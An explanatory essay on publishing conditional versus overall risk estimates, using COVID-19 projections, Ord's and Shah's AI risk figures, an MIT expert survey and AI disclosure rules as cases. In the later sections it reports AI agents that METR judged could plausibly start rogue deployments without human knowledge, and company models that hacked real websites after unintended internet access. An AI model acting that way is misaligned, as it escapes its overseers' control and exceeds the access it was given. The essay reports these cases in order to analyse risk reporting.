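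Readers can't work out the assumptions from the total. Another author might also think a strong response has a 70 percent chance, but that it would lower the risk only from 13.3 percent to 10 percent, which also gives a total of 11 percent. She thinks the response would lower the risk by about 3 percentage points, while the first author thinks it would lower it by 20, so they could publish the same estimate and disagree about whether to fund the response.

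Real responses come in more than two strengths. The formula extends easily to cover them, by multiplying the risk at each strength by the chance of that strength and adding the results. Defining "strong" is harder, and two estimates of the COVID-19 pandemic show how much can depend on the definition.

### Two COVID-19 projections

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published what became known as Report 9. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, simulated the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States under different policies. If each case infected 2.4 others at the start, they expected these deaths in Britain:

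| Assumed response | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No control measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Three months of home isolation and household quarantine, with distancing by people over 70 for a month longer | about 250,000 |
| Isolation and quarantine for two years, with distancing by everyone whenever intensive-care cases rise | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities also closing | 8,700 to 39,000 |

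For the US, the team estimated 2.2 million deaths with no response.

The researchers also tried other values for how fast the virus spreads, from 2.0 to 2.6 infections per case. With no response, estimated British deaths ranged only from 410,000 to 550,000 across these values. Uncertainty about what share of infected people would die mattered more, since it could have more than halved the estimate or raised it by over half. But the choice of response changed the estimate by a factor of up to 59.

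Ferguson and colleagues called the absence of any response "unlikely" in the sentence that introduced it. Earlier in the report they wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. They also listed the compliance they expected with each measure, such as half of households with quarantine and three-quarters of over-70s with distancing.

Ten days later the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington projected a much lower US figure of about 81,000 deaths over four months, with a range from 38,000 to 162,000. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, said that this assumed "continued and uninterrupted vigilance" by the public, health workers and government, and that the epidemic would become dramatically worse if people relaxed.

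By early April IHME had lowered the figure to about 60,000. The philosopher Schroeder (2021) writes in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* that the new figure assumed strict stay-at-home orders, closed schools, closed non-essential businesses and severe limits on travel in every state. It assumed that states without all of these measures would adopt the rest within seven days, and that every state would keep them in place until 30 May.

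That condition was part of IHME's method. The institute took the rise and fall of deaths in places the virus had reached earlier, such as Wuhan, and worked out where each US state was on a similar curve, rather than simulating how the virus passes from person to person. The earlier places had locked down, so the curve described an epidemic under lockdown.

Americans did respond, so nobody will know whether doing nothing would have killed 2.2 million of them. But they responded less than IHME had assumed, and 107,000 had died by the end of May. On 4 May IHME (2020) raised its projection to 134,475 deaths by early August, because people were moving around more and 31 states were about to ease their restrictions. IHME also switched to a new kind of model that day, so readers could not tell how much of the increase came from the weaker response rather than the new method.

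### What readers did with the conditions

Readers could easily miss the condition on Report 9's estimate. Healthcare Purchasing News put 2.2 million predicted US deaths in its headline but included the words "unmitigated epidemic" only in the text. The World Economic Forum (2020) made the condition clearer by printing "Do nothing" above the chart. But it also called this the worst case, which is not quite right. Ferguson and colleagues had left out the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals were overwhelmed, so doing nothing could have led to more deaths than they estimated.

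On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths in the UK were now unlikely to exceed 20,000, citing the continuing restrictions and the extra hospital capacity he expected. Truth or Fiction (2020) examined an article about this testimony and found that the news report behind it did not seem to support the article's claims. Report 9's figure of 510,000, published nine days earlier, assumed a different response. The report also contained estimates on both sides of 20,000 for a country that closed its schools and kept people apart, so Ferguson's new figure was not a retraction.

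The lower figure was still too optimistic. By 4 May, IHME was projecting 40,555 deaths in the UK by early August, and even the low end of its range was 29,657.

Critics of IHME's US projection mostly treated it as an unconditional forecast that had failed. Schroeder quotes headlines from Politico, which called the model "overly optimistic", and Vox, which asked why anyone was still listening to it. He thinks both misread it. IHME had titled its web page "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and it never argued that every state would lock down, as a forecaster would have had to. He reads 60,000 as a conditional estimate for the best case, and he thinks it should have alarmed people because the US was clearly not taking the measures it depended on.

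Schroeder himself supplies some of the evidence against this reading. Murray told Politico, "We were willing to make a forecast", and said he was surprised that most states had not acted as the model assumed. IHME also described its work as forecasting and offered it to hospitals for planning. (Schroeder discloses that he was a visiting fellow at IHME in 2010 and has written with Murray.) It seems unfair to blame readers for taking the number as a forecast when the institute's director did the same. Stating a condition in the title does not help much if the author then speaks as though the condition will hold.

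Whatever IHME intended, a toll of 107,000 cannot refute a claim about what would have happened under a strict national lockdown, but other evidence does count against the model. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* quotes the statistician Sally Cripps, whose team checked IHME's next-day death predictions. The true number fell outside IHME's 95 percent range 70 percent of the time, rather than the expected 5 percent or so. The University of Sydney's *US COVID-19 deaths "poorly predicted" by IHME model* (2020) reports that actual death rates in more than 70 percent of states were inconsistent with the predictions. Weak distancing this week can't explain errors in predicting tomorrow's deaths, because people who die of COVID-19 tomorrow caught it well before today.

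KQED also quotes Britta Jewell and her colleagues, who objected that IHME wrongly assumed distancing would work equally well everywhere. In the formula, that is a mistake about a, the risk with a response, whereas the headlines were about r, the chance of a response. Schroeder uses the model to estimate that failing to lock down led to about 47,000 more deaths by the end of May (107,000 minus 60,000). That estimate is correct only if IHME was right about the effect of a lockdown. Jewell's objection and Cripps's results both give reason to doubt that it was.

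The White House made a different mistake by citing the projection when it recommended a short extension of distancing. IHME had assumed far stronger measures than the White House had in mind and had made no estimate for weaker ones, so the projection could not support that decision.

### Why a warning that works can look like an error

If a frightening estimate persuades people to stay at home during an epidemic, fewer of them die, and the estimate looks exaggerated. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because, as the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* points out, carrying an umbrella has no effect on a storm.

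Publishing an estimate can greatly change the risk it describes. With the same risks of 5 and 25 percent, and a 20 percent chance of a strong response if nobody publishes anything, the total risk is 21 percent. Now suppose that each percentage point of published risk raises the chance of a strong response by 3 percentage points. Publishing 21 percent raises that chance to 83 percent, and the true risk falls to 8.4 percent. An author who foresaw this and published 8.4 percent would also be wrong, because the milder warning would make a strong response less likely and leave a risk of 16 percent. Only an estimate of about 13 percent would still be correct after publication.

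Hardly any author could find that figure in practice, because she would need to know how readers would react to each number she might publish. The conditional estimates avoid this problem, since the risk is 5 percent with a strong response and 25 percent without one, however many people read about it.

A reassuring estimate can become wrong in the same way, because people act on it. If an official reads that the risk is only 11 percent and decides that a response is unnecessary, the risk will be higher than 11 percent, since that figure assumed there would be a response.

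After the event, it is hard to tell a warning that worked from a false alarm. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a warning is correct, with the risks above, and a 50 percent chance that the danger is imaginary. It responds strongly and no catastrophe follows. This outcome had a 95 percent chance if the danger was real and was certain if it was imaginary, so the probability that the danger was real drops only from 50 percent to 49 percent. If the government had done nothing and no catastrophe had followed, the probability would have dropped to 43 percent. Neither sceptics nor the people who claim that their warning saved everyone can learn much from the fact that nothing happened after a strong response.

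The second group can be just as mistaken. In April 2020, when IHME's projections were falling, the biostatistician Ruth Etzioni worried that people would credit the government's response for the fall, though she thought the earlier predictions had been shaky. KQED's article adds that misplaced confidence in the measures could make people complacent about the next wave.

Better evidence comes from places that responded differently, and from predictions over periods too short for a response to change the outcome. Schroeder compares the US with Germany, which acted aggressively and had 9,000 deaths by the end of its first wave. Germany has about a quarter of the US population, so the proportional US figure would be 36,000, and 60,000 deaths was not an absurd estimate for a strict lockdown. One country is weak evidence, because Germany differs from the US in many other ways. A global AI catastrophe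 would affect every country, so even this comparison would be unavailable.

### Ord's 1 in 10 and Shah's 1 in 10

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or something comparably permanent, and unaligned AI is AI whose goals conflict with ours.

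Ord stated that his figures include "the possibility that we get our act together" and begin to take the risks very seriously. He noted that other authors often assume business as usual, meaning that concern and spending stay at current levels, and that his own estimates would have been "substantially higher" on that assumption. He rejected that assumption because he expected people to make substantial efforts as the risks grew. He wanted to estimate the actual chance of a catastrophe, which a business-as-usual figure would have overstated.

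Ord didn't give a business-as-usual figure for AI. The closest he came was an image of humanity heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun and removing one before pulling the trigger. Taken literally, the image implies a total risk of 2 in 6 without the extra efforts he expected and 1 in 6 with them. If AI risk also doubled under business as usual, it would be 1 in 5, but Ord offered the image tentatively and did not apply it to AI separately.

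The 1 in 5 is easy to confuse with a different estimate, because Ord has also used that number for the risk if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, this century. Together with his overall estimate of 1 in 10, this implies that he gave AGI an even chance of arriving this century.

Ord discloses which way his assumption moved the number, which is more than most authors do, but not how far. A critic of the book objected that Ord neglected how much quarantines and new medicines would help when he estimated the risk from engineered pandemics. Ord had already allowed for a response, but nobody can check whether he allowed enough without knowing how likely he thought it was and how much he expected it to achieve. Unlike a conditional estimate, one that includes a guess about the response also goes out of date as the actual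 response becomes known. Ord was guessing in 2020 how seriously people would take AI, and that is now partly known, so anyone who quotes his 1 in 10 should give the year.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has also said 1 in 10, but he explained in an online discussion after Ord's book came out that his figure assumed no action by longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's long-term future. If their work halved the risk, his overall estimate would be 1 in 20. When asked about surprisingly large efforts, he guessed 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, because many people would already be working on the problem and each addition would help less. If the efforts were very successful, he could imagine 1 in 1,000.

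Shah called the 1 in 20 "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10. During the discussion he raised both figures because he had become more worried about AI that improves very suddenly. His estimate without longtermists rose from 10 to roughly 15 percent, and his overall estimate from 5 to roughly 9 percent.

Shah compared his estimate with Ord's on the assumption that AGI arrives this century and longtermists do their work. Ord's risk was 1 in 5, about four times Shah's, which was slightly above 1 in 20. With Shah's revision, Ord's was about twice as high. Someone who only listed the two men's estimates side by side would wrongly conclude that they agreed. Readers also made the opposite mistake, citing Shah as an example of optimism among AI researchers without mentioning which efforts his number assumed.

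Ord and Shah differed even on what "no extra effort" meant. In Ord's business as usual, nobody increases their efforts. Shah removed only the longtermists, and expected plenty of other people to argue for caution about a decision as important as building powerful AI. According to Shah, Ord prefers not to set conditions because it is usually unclear what they include. That is a real difficulty, but leaving the condition out doesn't remove it, because Ord still had to imagine some level of effort to arrive at 1 in 10, and his readers have to guess what it was.

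### The MIT survey's two scenarios

In the MIT survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about each of 24 kinds of AI risk twice, once for each of two assumed responses. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to mitigate them.

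For each scenario, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, but more than 10 percent for five with pragmatic mitigations.

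| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks above 10 percent with mitigations were environmental harm, at 12 percent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 percent. All 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or more. Environmental harm was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with mitigations it had one of the highest chances of catastrophe. So the choice of scenario affects both the size of the estimates and which risks look most urgent.

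The survey gives no probability for either scenario, so it contains no overall forecast. Readers can make a rough one with the formula. The estimate for competition falls below 10 percent if the chance of pragmatic mitigations is above about 69 percent, since (16.6 − 10)/(16.6 − 7) is about 0.69. The estimate for dangerous capabilities stays above 10 percent whatever that chance is. A policymaker who wants to know which risks exceed 10 percent therefore needs to judge how likely pragmatic mitigations are for competition, but not for dangerous capabilities.

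Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario descriptions short. They feared that a precise condition, such as a percentage of GDP, would make experts focus on a number whose practical meaning even specialists could not judge. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies, such as voluntary testing or an international treaty. If so, the fall from 21.5 to 12 percent is an average over many imagined responses, and a government can't tell from it what any particular response would achieve.

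They also warn against adding up the results. The survey did not ask for the probability that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. If the eighteen risks, each at least 10 percent, were independent, that probability would be about 85 percent or more, but they are probably correlated. Several of the categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon.

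The condition is less prominent in what most people will see. MIT opens its public summary with the 18 risks and says the figure applies "under current trajectories". Readers could easily take that phrase to mean wherever the world is heading, including laws that governments are about to pass, but the experts were told to assume no new measures. The full definition appears further down. In the interactive version, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, the bars show business as usual unless the reader switches on the mitigations.

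MIT also argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. Business as usual is the right scenario for that argument because it shows what the action needs to prevent. But if governments are persuaded and act, critics in 2030 may compare the business-as-usual estimates for the 18 risks with a world those estimates did not describe.

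### A single forecast or a set of conditional estimates

Which kind of estimate is better depends on whether the reader can change the response. Schroeder gives the example of a hospital administrator buying ventilators, who can't change it. She needs to know how many patients will arrive, and an estimate that assumes a lockdown that won't happen would leave her with too few ventilators. An insurer setting aside money for AI accidents is in the same position. Both need an overall forecast that includes the author's best guess about the response.

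A governor deciding whether to order a lockdown needs conditional estimates, one for each option he is considering. A single forecast of deaths in his state would depend on the modeller's guess about what he will do, which would not help him decide. Both of the early COVID-19 projections were useful to him, but Report 9 was far more useful because it covered a range of policies with the same model. *Wrong but Useful* (2020), a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes Report 9 as a study of how many people might die under various distancing measures.

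Voters need both forecasts and conditional estimates. A forecast can help a voter decide how much AI risk should matter to her compared with climate change or crime. When she chooses between candidates, she needs to know how much difference they would make to the risk. Suppose the risk is 5 percent with a strong response and 25 percent without one, and that one candidate would make a strong response 70 percent likely and the other only 30 percent. The total risk would then be 11 percent under the first candidate and 19 percent under the second, a difference of 8 percentage points. A campaign that quoted only the conditional estimates would suggest a difference of 20 points, as if one candidate were certain to act and the other certain not to.

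Each kind of estimate can also mislead people who need it. A forecast presents the response as something that will happen anyway, so readers who could help bring it about may decide not to. It also lets an author hide a lot of optimism in one number. An author who thinks the risk is 25 percent without a response but is 95 percent sure of one can publish 6 percent, and few readers will realise that the figure depends mainly on a prediction about politics.

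The usual danger with conditional estimates is that people quote one without the other. Campaigners for regulation will tend to quote the 25 percent and companies the 5 percent, and both will be quoting accurately. An author can also choose a condition that nobody expects to hold because it gives a more striking result. If she publishes both estimates without saying how likely each condition is, many readers will probably assume the conditions are equally likely.

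An author can avoid most of this by publishing the risk with the response, the risk without it, the chance of the response, and the total risk. IHME came close later in 2020. Its June slides gave a "reference forecast" of what it thought most likely, along with alternative scenarios (IHME, 2020). On 24 June, IHME (2020) projected 179,106 US deaths by 1 October if people kept wearing masks at the current rate, and 146,047 if at least 95 percent wore them in public. A governor could see that wider mask use might save about 33,000 lives, and a hospital could plan for the higher figure. IHME also stated that it expected states to bring back strict distancing once daily deaths reached 8 per million, so readers knew that even the higher figure assumed some response. It did not give the chance that at least 95 percent of people would wear masks.

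The formula can also mislead because the risk in futures where people happen to respond can differ from the risk if a response were guaranteed. People are more likely to respond when the danger is obviously serious. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out very dangerous or only mildly dangerous. In the very dangerous case, the risk is 40 percent without a response and 10 percent with one, and governments respond 90 percent of the time. In the mild case, the risk is 10 percent without a response and zero with one, and governments respond 30 percent of the time.

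The risk would be 5 percent if a response were guaranteed in both cases and 25 percent if it were ruled out. But the risk is 7.5 percent among the futures where governments choose to respond, because most of those futures are the very dangerous kind, and 13.75 percent among the futures where they choose not to. A minister who compared the last two figures would think a response lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points, when guaranteeing one would lower it by 20 compared with ruling it out.

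The response formula gives the correct total of 10 percent only with 7.5 and 13.75 percent, but the minister needs 5 and 25 percent to make the decision. Experts asked for the risk "given a strong response" may give either kind of answer. If the estimate is for the minister, the author should ask them to imagine that a law guarantees the response. If she wants a forecast, she should ask them to imagine the futures in which governments choose that response.

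## Writing the disclosure

Several published standards set out what authors should report about an estimate. All of them require some account of data, methods or results, but only some require authors to explain their value judgments.

### What existing standards require

The main standard in global health is GATHER, an 18-item checklist published in *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (Stevens, Alkema, Black et al., 2016). It applies to estimates of death, disease and similar quantities across populations. Authors must define what they estimated, for whom and for what period, and name their funders. They must describe which data they excluded, give their formulas, explain how they chose the final model and make their data available. They must also state which sources of uncertainty their ranges include and leave out, discuss modelling assumptions that affect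 how to read the results, and explain why any new figures differ from earlier ones.

These rules make many choices visible without requiring anyone to defend them. If the town's water agency followed GATHER, a reader could discover that it had left benign tumours out of its count. The agency would not have to explain whom this favours. Researchers who publish a burden-of-disease study must print the formula that contains their discount rate, but they don't have to argue that a future year of life should count as much as a present one.

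EPA's *Risk Characterization Handbook* (2000) goes further. It gives the staff who write the last part of an assessment four principles of transparency, clarity, consistency and reasonableness. To be transparent, assessors should describe their assumptions and models, give plausible alternatives, identify gaps in the data and distinguish science from policy. An assessor who follows this last instruction has to write that the straight line down to low doses is agency policy, not a finding, and that another curve would also fit the data, but she doesn't have to explain why the agency prefers that policy.

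Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk in numbers, words or both. They then write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office, in which they explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full capability. They must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, including any safety margin, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

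A Model Report therefore has to contain both a value judgment and something close to a set of conditional estimates. The public may not see either in full, because companies only have to publish a summarised version, and only as far as others need it to assess or reduce the risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators before releasing a new frontier model. They don't have to explain why they consider the risk acceptable. The legislature made the main value judgment itself by defining a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, with an exception for reasonable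 statements made in good faith. A company that published only its most favourable estimate might break this rule, although the exception would make that hard to prove.

Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy requires each of its risk reports to give the company's criteria for choosing which threats to assess, its evidence, and its analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards. Each report must also say whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. The policy therefore requires Anthropic to explain two value judgments that SB 53 would let it leave out. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep to that description in future or report the change, so an assumption about safeguards becomes closer to a promise.

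The policy's list of required contents does not include a probability, although Anthropic (2026) describes risk reports on its policy web page as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The company can also rewrite the policy. It issued four versions between February and May 2026 and a fifth in July. The August report has a section on what changed, including new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, so readers can at least check whether a rating still means the same thing.

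| Standard | Data and methods | Value judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GATHER | Data, exclusions, formulas, sources of uncertainty | No explanation required, though authors name their funders |
| EPA's handbook | Models, alternatives, gaps in the data | Which choices are policy rather than science |
| EU code | Tests, estimates, assumptions about use | Why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| SB 53 | Summaries of assessments and results | No explanation required, because the law defines the harm |
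| Anthropic's policy | Evidence, safeguards, risk analysis | Why it chose these threats, and whether benefits justify the risks |

None of the three AI standards expressly requires a company to state whether each assumption raises or lowers the result. This may be partly because the laws drew on the companies' own practice. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

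The standards also use "catastrophic" to mean different things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence, and notes in a footnote that the company deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. In the MIT survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, 20,000 times SB 53's threshold. A company could therefore truthfully call catastrophic risk low in one document and substantial in another. Authors can avoid this confusion by giving the number of deaths or the amount of damage instead of calling a risk "catastrophic".

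### Words and numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had agreed on the phrase, but their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

One remedy is to define the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 percent, "unlikely" for at most 33 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1 percent. But readers tend not to apply definitions printed elsewhere. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that people interpreted the phrases as probabilities closer to 50 percent than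 the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the sentence gave the range beside the phrase.

The IPCC's scale would not suit most estimates of catastrophe. Its lowest category includes risks of both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion, a difference that matters a great deal if the harm is a pandemic. An author writing about rare disasters needs narrower categories at the bottom, perhaps one for each power of ten.

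Undefined probability words cause more trouble when an argument has several steps. In its August report, Anthropic describes things as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely", and combines these claims to reach an overall rating. The report is mainly about misalignment, which roughly means a model working towards something that a reasonable, fully informed person would object to. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains that for each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

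For kinds of misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, the commentary lists the three values as high, low and low. If "high" means nearly certain and the harm is measured as a fraction of a full catastrophe, the product is about 1 in 100 when "low" means one-tenth and about 1 in 10,000 when it means one-hundredth. Two readers could therefore accept every claim in the argument and estimate risks that differ by a factor of 100.

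Evaluators outside the companies also describe risk in words. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which the agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security measures.

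One complaint about the report is that it gave no probabilities, and its executive summary contains none. "Plausibly" could describe a 5 percent chance or a 50 percent chance, and a company deciding how much to spend on monitoring would want to know which. METR also expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially" within months. Without a number, it will be hard to judge later whether that forecast was right.

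There are reasonable arguments for leaving the numbers out. Nobody had a long record of rogue deployments to count, so any figure would have come from a few people's judgment. If METR had published a figure such as 7 percent, readers would have quoted it without the reasoning and compared it with other organisations' figures as if they all came from the same method. METR's separate assessment of means, motive and opportunity also helps a company more than a single probability would, because it shows which of the three to work on. METR was also mainly assessing the agents' capabilities rather than forecasting their behaviour.

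These are good arguments against writing "7 percent", but not against writing "somewhere between 5 and 30 percent, in our judgment". A range that wide doesn't suggest a measurement, and a reader who had imagined 60 percent can still see that she disagrees with the author. An author who can't narrow the risk to within a factor of 1,000 can say so, and readers will learn more from that than from "plausibly". The author should also round to the precision she has, because for most estimates of AI risk she couldn't explain why she wrote 0.37 percent rather than 0.38.

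### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Axios led its coverage of the August report with the higher misalignment rating, which Anthropic attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents. In one set of tests, the company's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

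The incidents were mainly evidence about how well Anthropic notices problems. Its case for low risk depends heavily on that ability, because much of the argument is that the company has seen no sign of dangerous misalignment and would probably have seen one if it existed. According to Mowshowitz, the report concludes that its claims together support a rating of "very low", but settles on "low" because of increased uncertainty. In September, Anthropic repeated the new rating in the document accompanying its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and again attributed it to "our increased uncertainty".

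Raising a rating for this reason is legitimate, because the company defines the risk as an expected amount of harm, and an expected amount should allow for the possibility that the argument is wrong. Suppose Anthropic's argument implies a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 if it is sound, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it isn't. These numbers are invented. With 99 percent confidence in the argument, the overall risk is

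0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000, or about 2 in 100,000.

With 90 percent confidence, it is

0.90 × 1/100,000 + 0.10 × 1/1,000, or about 11 in 100,000.

The overall risk is more than five times higher, although the argument still implies the same 1 in 100,000. Almost all of that overall risk now comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

A different discovery could have led to the same result. Suppose the company had remained 99 percent confident in its argument but learned that its models were more dangerous than it had thought, so that the argument now implied a risk of 1 in 10,000. The overall risk would again be about 11 in 100,000, and the label would again be "low". But the company would need stronger safeguards or less dangerous models, whereas in the first case it needs better monitoring and an outside check of its reasoning.

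A label can also stay the same while the risk rises. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of a new model "very low, but higher than" that of its earlier models. By the company's own account, the risk rose then, and the change of label in August largely reflected a loss of confidence. A reader who followed only the labels would think that nothing happened in April and that the models had become more dangerous by August.

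The August rating could hardly have been "very low", because Anthropic rates one part of the total risk, that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model, as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz noticed this too, and added that because of the uncertainty he would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted all of the company's other claims.

The two reports are slightly harder to compare because Anthropic renamed the threat from "sabotage" in February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August, though the descriptions are similar. Anthropic did explain why the rating changed, as GATHER would require for a health estimate. Without that explanation, outside readers could not have told a change in likelihood from a change in confidence.

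The IPCC keeps the two apart with a second scale, on which authors rate their confidence in a finding by how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Using the invented numbers, an AI company could do the same in three sentences: "Our argument implies a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. We are 90 percent confident in the argument, down from 99 percent in our last report, and if the argument is wrong, the risk could be 1 in 1,000. Overall, we estimate about 1 in 10,000."

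Separate statements would also help outside reviewers, who may accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarized their verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

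### Experiments on stating uncertainty

Authors may worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including a replication with a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read short texts with a figure on a subject such as unemployment or immigration. Some saw the figure alone, some with a numerical range, and others with a verbal statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. They then rated how uncertain the figure seemed and how much they trusted it and its source.

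People noticed when the text mentioned uncertainty, but their trust fell only a little. Most of the fall came from verbal statements. Numerical ranges had little effect, possibly because a range shows readers how large the uncertainty is, while "could be higher or lower" leaves them to guess.

Newer experiments had similar results. Kerr, van der Bles, Dryhurst and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed COVID-19 statistics to about 10,500 people in ten countries. Adding a numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source. In another experiment, vague statements that uncertainty existed could reduce trust in both, though this varied between countries.

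Admitting that the evidence is poor has a clearer downside. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, Schneider, Freeman, Spiegelhalter and van der Linden (2021) told some participants that the evidence for a protective measure was low quality. These participants trusted the information less and thought the measure less effective than participants told that the evidence was good. People ought to rely less on a poorly supported claim, so this result isn't a reason to keep quiet about weak evidence.

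Official statistics usually have fairly narrow ranges, and readers know they are based on counts. An estimate of AI catastrophe isn't based on counts, and the top of its range may be five or fifty times the bottom. Readers might take such a wide range as honesty or as a sign that the author knows nothing, and these experiments don't show which. They do support a modest rule that an author who mentions uncertainty should put a range beside the number instead of adding a general sentence about uncertainty.

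### A sample disclosure

A hypothetical company sells an AI model that could help someone carry out a biological attack. The company estimates that the risk of such an attack would be 1 in 100 a year without safeguards. Safeguards that stopped 90 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would reduce the risk to 1 in 1,000, and safeguards that stopped half would reduce it to 5 in 1,000. The company's disclosure could read as follows.

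> We estimate a chance of about 2 in 1,000 that somebody will use our model to help carry out a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people during 2027. Without safeguards, the chance would be 1 in 100. That figure is our judgment after consulting 12 biosecurity specialists, whose own estimates ran from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30. It assumes that people who get good answers from the model can also do the laboratory work, which is cautious and makes the risk look higher. The chance falls to 1 in 1,000 if our safeguards stop 90 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and to 5 in 1,000 if they stop half. In our judgment, the first case has a probability of 80 percent and the second 20 percent. The 90 percent comes from a test in which the safeguards stopped 270 of our staff's 300 attempts to obtain dangerous help. Real attackers may be more skilled or more patient, so this figure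 is probably optimistic and makes the risk look lower. The 50 percent is our untested guess at how the safeguards would perform against skilled attackers. The range of 1 to 5 in 1,000 reflects only our doubts about the safeguards, not the disagreement among the specialists. We also assume that we will keep the safeguards running on every product all year, which is optimistic because any lapse would raise the risk. We assume that governments will introduce no new controls on laboratory supplies, which makes our estimate too high if they do, and that the number of people who attempt an attack will stay the same, which could be wrong in either direction. We counted only attacks that kill at least 1,000 people because we think society would find it hardest to recover from those, so the total harm from misuse, including smaller attacks, injuries and economic damage, will be higher than our estimate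 suggests. We count an attack even if the attacker could have obtained the same help from another company's model, so our figure is higher than the risk we add. We earn 40 percent of our revenue from this model and would lose money if a higher estimate forced us to restrict it. The team that built the safeguards also tested them, and nobody outside the company has checked this estimate. We will publish a new one if testers get past the safeguards in more than 20 percent of attempts, or if we find that the safeguards were off on any product.

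The first paragraph of the disclosure states the harm, the period, the forecast and the conditions, because other people will quote that paragraph. The company assigns an 80% probability to a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a 20% probability to a risk of 5 in 1,000. Its forecast is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8 in 1,000, which it rounds to 2. The disclosure leads with this forecast rather than 1 in 1,000, which is the risk if the safeguards work as well as they did in the company's own test. A reader who thinks the two cases are equally likely can weight them equally and get 3 in 1,000.

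She can also work out the wider range that the company chose not to put at the top. Combining the highest specialist estimate with the weaker safeguards gives 1 in 60, which is 50 times the 1 in 3,000 that comes from combining the lowest estimate with the stronger safeguards. The company could reasonably have led with this wider range, but readers would then have found it harder to see how much the risk depends on the safeguards, which are the part the company controls.

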